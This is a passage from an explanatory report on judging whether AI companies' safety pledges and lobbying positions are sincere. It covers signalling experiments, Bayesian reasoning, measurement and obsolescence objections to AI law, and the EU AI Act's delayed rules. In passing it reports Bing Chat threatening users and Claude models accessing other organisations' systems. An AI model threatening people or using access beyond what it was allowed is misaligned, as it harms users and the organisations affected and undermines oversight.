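Low costs made threats more credible only when the costs were reducible. With sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs, low-cost threats were rated slightly less credible than costless ones, though not significantly so, perhaps because a weak signal suggests that the sender was unwilling to send a stronger one. High costs made threats clearly more credible when the costs were sunk or reducible, and somewhat more credible with tied hands. With instalment costs, the difference between high and zero cost was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount costs that an actor has yet to incur.

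These results show what audiences believe, which may differ from what they should believe. Respondents never learned whether X was bluffing, and a threat of war differs greatly from a promise to test a model. In the experiment on sunk costs, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible, so such threats persuade some people. Quek also describes an earlier experiment in which people played a signalling game for real incentives. Players he randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal was informative. But players who received it were no more likely to back down than those who didn't. Because audiences can overlook informative signals and believe uninformative ones, public reactions to a pledge are a poor guide to its sincerity.

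### An experiment on volunteering for inspection

In *License to Cheat*, Gino, Krupka and Weber (2012) tested whether people who refuse inspection behave worse. Their 276 participants at Carnegie Mellon University each had four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, and then reported how many grids they had solved. The experimenters compared each score with that of a random opponent and paid $6 for the higher score and $3 for the lower, so anyone who cheated might be taking money from someone else in the room.

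The experimenters checked every score in one condition and none in another. In the remaining four, participants chose before starting whether to have their own score checked. These four differed in whether other participants could see the choice and whether people chose simultaneously or in turn.

Participants solved an average of 5.40 grids when checks were compulsory and reported solving 9.07 when there were none. When participants could choose whether to be checked, the average was 12.20, even though 42% volunteered. Those who declined reported an average of 14.94.

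Declining to have scores checked was therefore a strong sign of cheating, and a second task supports this. All participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, and whoever reported the higher number again earned more money. People who had faced compulsory checks in the first task reported 3.93 on average, close to the 3.5 expected from honest reports. Those who had been given a choice reported 4.69 on average, and the excess came mainly from those who had declined.

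The choice seems to have changed behaviour as well as revealed it. Total cheating was higher than when nobody was checked, but it should have been about the same if dishonest people had merely sorted themselves into the unchecked group. Gino and colleagues suggest that people who had chosen to keep the option to cheat felt freer to use it. If the same is true of companies, refusing an inspector would predict worse conduct even by a company that had no plan to misbehave when it refused.

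People who chose to have their scores checked averaged 8.43 grids, well above the 5.40 of people who had no choice, so accepting checks probably reflected greater skill at the task as well as honesty. A developer might likewise accept an inspector because it expects to pass.

Volunteering also revealed less about motive when others could see it. Participants volunteered 52.7% of the time in public but only 31.5% of the time in private. When they chose publicly and in turn, 80% of the later participants volunteered in groups where the first person had done so, compared with 32% in the other groups. There were only nine such groups. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer reveals more about its motives by accepting inspection before its rivals than by following them.

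Refusal is weaker evidence about companies than about these participants. An honest participant had nothing to hide on a sheet of sums, but an honest developer may worry about revealing trade secrets or about an inspector leaking a dangerous capability. Unchecked participants could also cheat without being caught, whereas whistleblowers may expose a company that cheats.

The data in *License to Cheat* are also open to question because Francesca Gino co-wrote it. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four of her studies (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She denies any misconduct. Her co-author Erin Krupka gives an account of the paper in *Living #87*, part of the Many Co-Authors project, in which Gino's co-authors account for their joint work. Krupka says that she attended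 every session at Carnegie Mellon, entered the data herself and analysed them with Roberto Weber, and that nobody had an opportunity to manipulate them. The co-authors do not plan to retract the article, but they have not posted the data, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the general finding that people who decline checks cheat more.

### How much one act should change an estimate

Most acts are neither proof of motive nor worthless as evidence. The likelihood ratio measures where an act falls in between. It is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule then says how to update:

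posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of sincerity before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%.

Suppose a company opposed a bill because it fixed the details of safety tests in law, and legislators then redrafted it so that an agency could revise the tests. An observer starts with even odds that the company is sincere. All the probabilities here are invented:

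| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a pledge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| Backs the redrafted bill | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% |
| Opposes the redrafted bill | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 32% |

The signature doesn't change the probability that the company is sincere. Supporting the redrafted bill raises it to 80%. Opposing the bill lowers it to about 32%, a smaller shift, because a sincere company might have a second objection that the new draft doesn't address.

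The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting odds. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 4 would end at even odds after seeing the company back the bill. Two people who agree on how strong that evidence is can still disagree about the company if they started with different odds.

The answer is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it, and these depend on the circumstances. If everyone knows that the bill will fail, an insincere company loses nothing by backing it. Raising the probability that such a company backs the bill from 0.15 to 0.5 cuts the likelihood ratio to 1.2 and the final probability to about 55%.

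Even a purely self-interested company may want a bill to pass. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one developer that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, minimum safety standards leave both developers better off and the product safer, because the law requires investments that neither could otherwise trust the other to make. In other cases, a weak standard leads the first developer to invest less, and the product ends up less safe than with no rule. An observer should therefore look at what a bill requires before counting support for it as a sign of sincerity.

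### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several observations is correct only if the observations are independent once the motive is given. This means that someone who already knew a company's motive could not predict its stance on a second bill any better by learning its stance on the first. Under that condition, if a company opposes three bills like the one in the example, three factors of 0.47 take the probability of sincerity from 50% down to about 9%.

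Positions on similar bills are rarely independent in this sense. The same lawyer may have written all three letters, or one sincere objection may apply to all three bills. The likelihood ratio for the second letter therefore has to use probabilities that take the first letter into account. Suppose that, after opposing one bill, a sincere company would oppose the next with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.95. The second letter then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, and lowers the probability of sincerity only from 32% to 31%.

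The same goes for favourable evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Joint Commitment and the Paris Call, but the second signature adds little because a company willing to sign one undemanding text would probably sign another. Tracing an actor's positions over time helps most when its incentives have changed, because it could then easily have changed its position too. Accepting an inspection and supporting a bill are together better evidence than supporting two bills, unless both acts come from a single publicity campaign.

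### Imitation, wealth and changing motives

A test of sincerity tends to become less reliable once companies know about it. If journalists start treating support for a redrafted bill as proof of good faith, insincere companies have more reason to support it. If their probability of doing so rose from 0.15 to 0.45, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.33, and support would raise a 50% estimate of a company's sincerity only to 57%. Rosenstock lists this kind of gaming among the main problems for signals about AI, along with how easy a signal is to fake.

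Imitation can benefit the public. If a company accepts a rigorous inspector purely for show, its models will still get the same scrutiny as anyone else's. But the public gains nothing when a company copies only the language of its rivals' policies. This is a reason to prefer tests based on acts that would reduce harm even if the motive were selfish.

Wealth distorts signals too. A $20 million testing programme might be a trivial expense for Google but more than a start-up can raise. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in what they would do if nobody were watching and in how easily they can improve on it for show. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming the signal and less about what they would naturally do. A lavish AI safety programme announced while legislators are debating a strict law may therefore reveal more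 about a company's resources than about its intentions.

Judging costs relative to what a company can afford would help, but it doesn't solve the problem for small developers. Rosenstock notes that companies may not be able to send expensive signals and still compete successfully. A sincere start-up might skip an inspection because the delay would bankrupt it, so the lack of a costly signal is weaker evidence of insincerity in a poor company than in a rich one.

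Even an honest signal can go out of date. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which an actor's motives change after it sends the signal because new people take charge or the old ones change their minds. They also describe a "power shift" problem, in which a loss that looks large today may look trivial once powerful AI has greatly increased what the actor stands to gain from breaking its word. They are writing about the United States and its adversaries, but companies have the same problems. A $50 million penalty might restrain a developer now but be a minor expense if its next model earns a hundred times as much.

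### Whose motive is it?

The calculations so far treat an actor as either sincere or insincere, but motives can be mixed. A company that means to keep only the easy parts of a pledge would probably back a modest bill and oppose a demanding one. So support for the modest bill would be good evidence that a company will run basic tests, but poor evidence that it would delay a profitable release if a test went badly.

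Disagreements among a company's staff also complicate the evidence. Researchers may want to publish a model's worst test results, while policy staff worry that legislators will quote them. Lawyers may remove firm promises from a safety policy because plaintiffs could cite them in court. The resulting policy may be vague even if everyone who worked on it cares about safety, and an outsider could easily mistake the lawyers' caution for bad faith. CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs of signaling differently than governments do.

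*Decoding Intentions* itself became the subject of such a conflict. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on OpenAI's board when it came out. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her because the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. In an email to colleagues, he called it dangerous to OpenAI at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. Her board seat may have given her a better view of OpenAI than most researchers had, but it was also a possible conflict of interest.

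Toner's criticism and Altman's reprimand each revealed something about the person who made it. An observer who treated OpenAI as a single actor could have taken the criticism as a sign that the company was open, or the reprimand as a sign that it was not. Knowing who can delay a release, and whether anyone can overrule them, is more useful for predicting what a company will do.

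## The objection that the technology cannot yet be measured well enough

A binding rule needs a way to tell compliance from breach. A speed limit works because the police can measure a car's speed and the driver can read it on the dashboard. A law against releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon needs an equivalent test, and opponents of such laws often argue that no test is reliable enough. Someone can hold this view and still believe that AI is very dangerous.

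Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 100 models in a year, 5 of them dangerous, and that a legally required test catches 60% of the dangerous models but also fails 20% of the harmless ones. The law would block 3 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and it would let the other 2 dangerous models go on sale with an official pass. The pass could itself cause harm if it led customers to stop taking precautions. Developers would also have a reason to raise their test scores without making their models safer. Under a pledge, a developer that suspects a false alarm can investigate and overrule it.

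But an unreliable test can still be better than none. Without the law, all 5 dangerous models would go on sale. The law in this example does more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as blocking a harmless one (19 divided by 3). So the objection depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on how unreliable the tests are.

### How far the premise holds

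Researchers who want AI regulated also think many of the tests are poor. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that standardised, simplified benchmarks are often bad proxies for real-world effects. For example, developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make harmful statements about a demographic group, but the model will still express subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with that group. The model would pass a test that looked only for offensive statements. The paper also cites Ren and colleagues' finding that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability.

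The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (2024), a forerunner of the International AI Safety Report, identified a more basic problem, which is that researchers always study AI systems in settings that differ from the changing ones in which people use them. Better benchmarks can narrow this gap but probably can't close it. Most of this research dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of how often they occur in current tests.

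Tests are also better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have been given the wrong tools or too little time. The objection is therefore stronger against a law that treats passing a test as proof of safety than against one that imposes duties once someone has demonstrated a dangerous ability. It is weaker still against rules about incidents, because people can learn of incidents without better benchmarks. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems.

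### When penalising all risk-taking does harm

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when a regulator penalises risk without knowing how large it is. Two teams race to complete W steps of development. A careful team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless team skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The winner gets a large prize, B, which the teams share if they finish together. If a careless team wins, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability p.

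When the prize is much larger than the teams' other income, there are three cases:

- **Low risk, p < 1 − 1/s.** Both teams earn more if both skip the precautions, and competition leads them to do so.
- **Intermediate risk, between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).** Both would earn more if both were careful, but competition pushes them to be careless.
- **High risk, p > 1 − 1/(3s).** Both earn more by being careful, and competition leads them there without a rule.

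The boundary between low and intermediate risk comes from comparing average earnings per round. Two careful teams earn B/2W each, and two careless ones earn (1 − p)sB/2W each, so the careless teams earn more only if (1 − p)s is greater than 1. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are at 33% and 78%.

Regulators need to intervene only when the risk is intermediate. A penalty for all carelessness would help there, but if it is easy to impose and severe enough, it also makes teams careful across much of the low-risk range, where skipping precautions is better for them and for social welfare as the model measures it. To avoid this, regulators would have to know p and s in advance. Han and colleagues point out that they usually can't, especially when a technology is new, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

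In the model, carelessness can be socially beneficial even when it carries a 30% chance of disaster, because a disaster wipes out the careless team's winnings and harms no one else. If it also harmed outsiders by h times the prize, the lower boundary would fall to (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s = 1.5 and h = 9, carelessness would be beneficial only if the risk were below about 3%. The worry about over-regulation is therefore more persuasive for software that recommends films than for an AI model that might help someone start an epidemic.

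Han and colleagues' remedy is to let teams choose whether to promise to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both teams join. If a team joins and then cheats, either the other team or an outside institution punishes it. A team that openly refuses to join can skip the precautions without punishment. In simulations where teams tend to copy successful strategies, open refusers dominate when the risk is low. Across part of the intermediate range of risk, teams that join, keep their word and punish cheats are the most common. When the risk is high, most teams take precautions without any agreement.

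This result depends on the penalty. Without one, a team that cheats a careful partner earns (1 − p)sB/W instead of B/2W, so cheating earns more whenever p is below 1 − 1/(2s). With s = 1.5, that threshold is 67%, and most of the range where the agreement is needed falls below it. In the simulations, the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so it falls behind the careful team. Han and colleagues also found that cheats may survive when punishment is inefficient, for example when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

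"Voluntary" in their title therefore describes only the decision to join. A team that has joined is under something like a contract, whereas a company that breaks the Joint Commitment faces no penalty. Companies can use the model to argue against penalising all risky development, but not for pledges without sanctions. If anything, it supports a law that lets developers choose whether to sign a safety commitment and fines those who sign and then break it. A company that cites the danger of over-regulation and then opposes such a law needs another reason. It might point out that the model covers only a short race between two teams, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more teams.

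### Demands for evidence, and rules that produce it

One of Casper and colleagues' two replies to the measurement objection is historical. Industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Opponents of action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change made similar arguments. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom said in his veto of SB 1047 that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

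Casper and colleagues also note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers should have known this, but a financial interest doesn't show that someone is insincere. The tobacco comparison shows that calls for more evidence are useful to people who want delay, but honest scientists ask for evidence too, so the demand alone does little to distinguish the two groups. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes this demand as one camp.

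Their other reply is more useful for telling motives apart. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence.

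Casper and colleagues list 15 such goals, including registering frontier models with a government body, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of serious incidents. When they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a full incident-reporting requirement, and none fully required independent risk assessments.

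Without reporting duties, the evidence may never appear. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing down the dangers they find, since a plaintiff's lawyer may later show those documents to a jury. An industry that opposes reporting duties because too little is known would therefore be helping to prolong the lack of knowledge it uses as an excuse.

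Casper and colleagues consider the objection that their proposals would burden developers. They answer that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. This answer may understate the difficulties. A reporting law still has to define an incident, and outside evaluators with access to an unreleased model could leak it. But a company can raise these objections about burden and design without claiming that dangerous capabilities are impossible to measure.

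Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. A company that opposes incident reporting for this reason is worried about how the evidence might be used, rather than about having too little of it.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is some evidence against the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical material. It is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular, because the business group is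 much broader and a company may describe its own experience without citing anything.

### What a sincere objector would do

A company that opposes a law only because the tests are poor should want better tests and be willing to say what would change its mind. For example, it might say that it would accept a legal test for help with making pathogens once two independent laboratories could examine the same models and agree on nine out of ten. Such a statement is easy to make but constrains the company later, because everyone can see if the laboratories reach that standard and the company then demands a higher one. A company that wants indefinite delay is better off keeping its standard vague. Even an honest objector that can't yet name a standard should be able to explain what is wrong with a particular test and what kind of result would be an improvement.

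A company's support for incident reporting and outside evaluators' access is stronger evidence of sincerity. Neither measure requires agreement on how much capability is too much, so a company can't easily oppose them by arguing that measurement is immature. Both are also riskier for a company with something to hide. A company that only fears leaks could propose confidential reports to a government body or ask evaluators to work on its premises. Opposing every version would be hard to reconcile with wanting more evidence.

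Paying for research on measurement is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it is a sunk cost that an insincere company can also afford. It is stronger evidence if the company gives up control over the results. A company that funds researchers and lets them publish unfavourable findings about its models risks bad publicity that it could avoid by using an internal testing team.

The terms of a proposed delay also matter. A company that asks legislators to wait "until the science is ready" can argue indefinitely that it isn't ready. One that accepts a fixed date gives up this option, although it may reasonably ask for a review shortly beforehand in case the tests are still bad. A rule could also start when suitable tests exist or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. This should suit someone whose only concern is measurement, since early progress on the tests would bring the rule forward.

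### Are the tests good enough to release a model?

Yew and Judge noticed that companies express confidence in evaluations in their safety frameworks but doubt them in debates about legislation. This contrast doesn't prove bad faith. A better test is to ask who would bear the consequences of a wrong result.

A developer loses sales if a legal test wrongly fails a harmless model, but much of the harm falls on other people if the developer's own test wrongly passes a dangerous one. A developer that distrusts legal tests should therefore be at least as cautious when a model passes its own. It should write that its testers did not find a dangerous ability, rather than that the model lacks one, and it should add safeguards or limit access where the result is unclear. An outsider can check for this caution by comparing a company's letter to legislators with the safety documents for its next model,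 preferably where both discuss the same test.

The letter and the release can differ for innocent reasons. They may concern different dangers, and a company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it if the tests turn out to be wrong. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can't recall the copies, so relying on tests for that release while calling them too immature for a law would be a serious inconsistency.

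In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic said the science was young, but it later withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of evidence of danger, and it has proposed a testing law of its own. One wouldn't expect this record from a company that calls tests immature only when they threaten its revenue. But one decision to hold back a model doesn't show how carefully the company treats reassuring results, which are the ones that lead to releases.

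### Europe's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The European Union accepted a version of the measurement argument in the case of its AI Act. The Act imposes obligations on "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, for instance in employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. Others are part of products already subject to EU safety law. Few of these systems resemble the frontier models in the recent pledges, but they raised the same question of whether companies could know what compliance required.

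Harmonised standards were meant to provide the answer by turning the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. A company that follows them is presumed to have complied. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

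On 3 July 2025, the heads of large European companies asked the Commission to delay AI Act obligations for two years. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counts 46 executives, from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the model developer Mistral. Their letter, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes at length, covered the high-risk obligations due in August 2026 and the obligations for general-purpose models due in August 2025, for which the code of practice was late too. The Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if the compliance tools weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

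The executives were right that tools were missing, and they asked for a fixed period of two years. But they wanted that time partly for "further simplification of the new rules", which the late standards do not explain. Someone who accepted the rules and lacked only the technical details would have needed more time, not different rules. The letter is therefore consistent with mixed motives. Most of its signatories were open about their interest in competitiveness, so even a purely commercial motive would not make them safety-washers. Mistral later signed the Paris Call, so it is closer to the pattern of supporting a pledge and resisting a law.

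Six days later, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay (EDRi, *Open letter*, 2025). The Commission still proposed one on 19 November 2025. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the obligations would start six months (for high-risk uses) or twelve months (for products) after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Even if the tools were not ready, the obligations would start by 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and by 2 August 2028 for products.

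This is close to the arrangement that a sincere objector should accept, and the responses to it differed:

| Group | Position on the starting date |
|---|---|
| SMEunited (small businesses) | Link it to harmonised standards and official guidance |
| Connect Europe and GSMA (telecommunications) | One year after the standards are in place |
| CCIA Europe (computer and communications companies) | Fix it at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
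| BEUC (consumers) | Concerned about the delay |

SMEunited's position follows most directly from the complaint about missing standards. CCIA Europe accepted an end date, but it chose the latest dates in the proposal and gave up the possibility of an earlier start if the standards were ready sooner. It may have wanted certainty, since companies plan more easily around a known date, or it may have wanted more time.

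Connect Europe and GSMA also supported a proposal to stop requiring companies to register certain systems that the companies had decided were not high-risk. Registration is a process rule that companies can follow without a finished technical standard. The cost of paperwork, or a belief that the register was useless, explains their support better than difficulty in measuring the technology does.

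The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* called the procedure "deeply flawed" and said the changes went far beyond technical ones.

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports. The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dropped the link to the standards and fixed the starting dates at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as CCIA Europe had asked. This postponed the obligations by 16 and 12 months respectively. The main reasons the legislators gave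 were delays in the standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

Neither reason shows that high-risk systems are impossible to measure. The committees had not finished their work, which is a different problem from a lack of scientific knowledge. The same law also added a ban, applicable since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Providers must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, judged partly against the state of the art. When legislators considered the harm urgent, they were evidently willing to impose a duty without waiting for a harmonised standard.

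The end date also doesn't apply to every system. A high-risk system already on the market when the obligations start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that first sells a recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it. A company's acceptance of a fixed date is weaker evidence of sincerity when the company can gain a lasting exemption by putting its system on the market before then.

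By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act over-regulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels only gave itself more time.

In 2025 the standards were missing, so sincere and insincere companies both had reason to ask for a postponement. If the standards are ready well before December 2027 and the same companies ask again, they will need a different justification, and their request will reveal more about their motives than the first one did. If the standards are late again, a second request will reveal little more than the first, unless the companies helped make them late.

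## The objection that legal definitions will go out of date

A law based on a sound measurement can still fail a few years later because the thing it measures no longer matters. In 1986 the US Congress required police to get a warrant for stored emails, but only for the first 180 days, because few people then kept messages for longer. People now keep them for decades. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects older emails too, but almost forty years after passing the law, Congress had still not changed the 180-day wording.

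Statutes go out of date because technology changes faster than legislatures amend them. Amending a law takes as many votes as passing one, and by the time it needs amending, legislators may care more about something else. Companies also arrange their business around a law's wording, which gives them a reason to oppose changing it. In France, where several labour regulations begin at 50 employees, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found an unusual number of firms with just under 50.

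### Precise rules and broad standards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone decides what the law requires. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, because legislators fix its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time a driver, lawyer or judge applies it. Rules therefore tend to be better when the same situation comes up often, because writing a rule once saves work in many cases.

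This comparison also depends on how long a rule stays up to date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise testing rule costs $10 million more to write than a broad standard and saves $100,000 each time someone applies it. It pays for itself after 100 uses, which takes five years if developers release 20 covered models a year. If the rule goes out of date after two years, the standard is cheaper. Frontier AI has few developers and changes fast, and both facts favour standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse.

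The worry about obsolete definitions is therefore an argument against precise rules, and only indirectly against having a law. Standards have a real drawback because a developer may not learn what "reasonable" meant until it is in court. But if a company rejects rules as too rigid and standards as too vague, there is no law it could accept, unless it can describe some mixture of the two.

### What a computing-power threshold stands for

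The best-known precise rule in AI law is based on the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it requires developers of such models to do extra work to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 for reporting to the government, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier developers, also uses 10^26.

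These numbers were a proxy for capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the European threshold roughly covered that generation of models and its successors. The American threshold was higher than any known model had needed when Biden signed the order. Legislators had good reasons to use computation, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and can't easily disguise it.

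The link to capability weakens as training becomes more efficient. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If C₀ is the amount needed today, the amount needed after t months is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about 27 months, and after that a developer could reach it without crossing the EU's threshold. At the fast and slow ends of the range, this would take about 17 and 47 months.

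Developers have also learned to use computation when a model answers a question instead of when they train it. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it replies, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result, and none of this counts towards a training threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which by a common approximation took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the EU's threshold. The approximation multiplies the number of parameters a model uses at each step (37 billion for V3) by the number of word fragments in its training data (14.8 trillion), and then by six.

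Meanwhile, cheaper hardware pushed more ordinary models over the threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the efficient and dangerous ones, while lowering it would catch more of both. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds, but only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

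Definitions based on inputs are easy to apply but go out of date. A definition based on what a model can do should stay relevant for longer, because help with making a pathogen is as dangerous from a small model as from a large one. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to measure the ability, and a company can again object that the tests are immature. A company may sincerely see both problems, but if it raises whichever one defeats the definition under discussion, no definition will ever satisfy it.

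### Drafting a law that can change

Legislators have several ways to keep a law current, and each makes it harder for companies to know what they will have to do:

| Method | How it works | Cost in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated updating | An agency changes a definition without a new statute | The agency may move the line at any time, perhaps for political reasons |
| Review date | Officials or legislators must reconsider the law by a set date | Small, but the review may change nothing |
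| Sunset clause | The law lapses unless legislators renew it | Nobody knows whether the duty will survive, so companies may put off paying for compliance |
| Fixed duty, revisable detail | The statute states the duty, and a code or technical standard says how to fulfil it | The detail may arrive late or demand more than companies expected |
| Framework treaty with protocols | States agree on general terms and add specific rules later | States can't tell which protocols will follow or who will join them |

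The AI Act combines several of these. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other signs, such as its number of users, suggest that it poses a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose one. In California, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

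The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the ozone layer, is a useful precedent. A two-thirds majority of its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change then binds all of them. States that joined accepted some uncertainty about their future duties in exchange for a treaty that they could update as the science developed.

### What someone worried about obsolescence would accept

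Someone who opposes a bill only because its definition will go out of date should be willing to suggest a better one. Suggesting one is easy, so the content of the suggestion matters. A developer gives better evidence of sincerity by proposing to replace a computing threshold with a list of dangerous capabilities that it knows its next model may have than by proposing a definition that excludes everything it makes.

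Accepting a binding duty that an agency can update is even better evidence of sincerity. A sincere company may still refuse, because the agency could make the law stricter as well as more accurate, and a developer planning a two-year project might fear a change halfway through. It could then ask for a notice period or a limit on how far the agency may move the threshold. A company that rejects both an adjustable threshold and a fixed one is probably worried about the duty itself.

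A sincere objector should also dislike rigid wording that works in its favour. Exemptions for open-source models or for start-ups below a revenue floor can go out of date just as a threshold can. The same applies to the proposed US moratorium on state AI laws, which would keep the states' rules fixed while the technology changed. Silence about such provisions proves little, since lobbyists have limited time and are paid to argue for their employer's interests. It is harder to reconcile sincerity with asking for a permanent exemption while warning legislators that AI changes every few months.

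### The EU's code of practice

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds flexible detail to a binding law, so it comes close to what someone who raises this objection should want. The AI Act imposes the duties, and the code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. Signing is optional, but a developer that refuses must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission's AI Office can arrange revisions of the code without any change to the Act.

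The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a safety framework and assesses at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept and reports serious incidents within deadlines of two to fifteen days. Much of the chapter works as a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the developer chooses its own risk levels and has to justify them.

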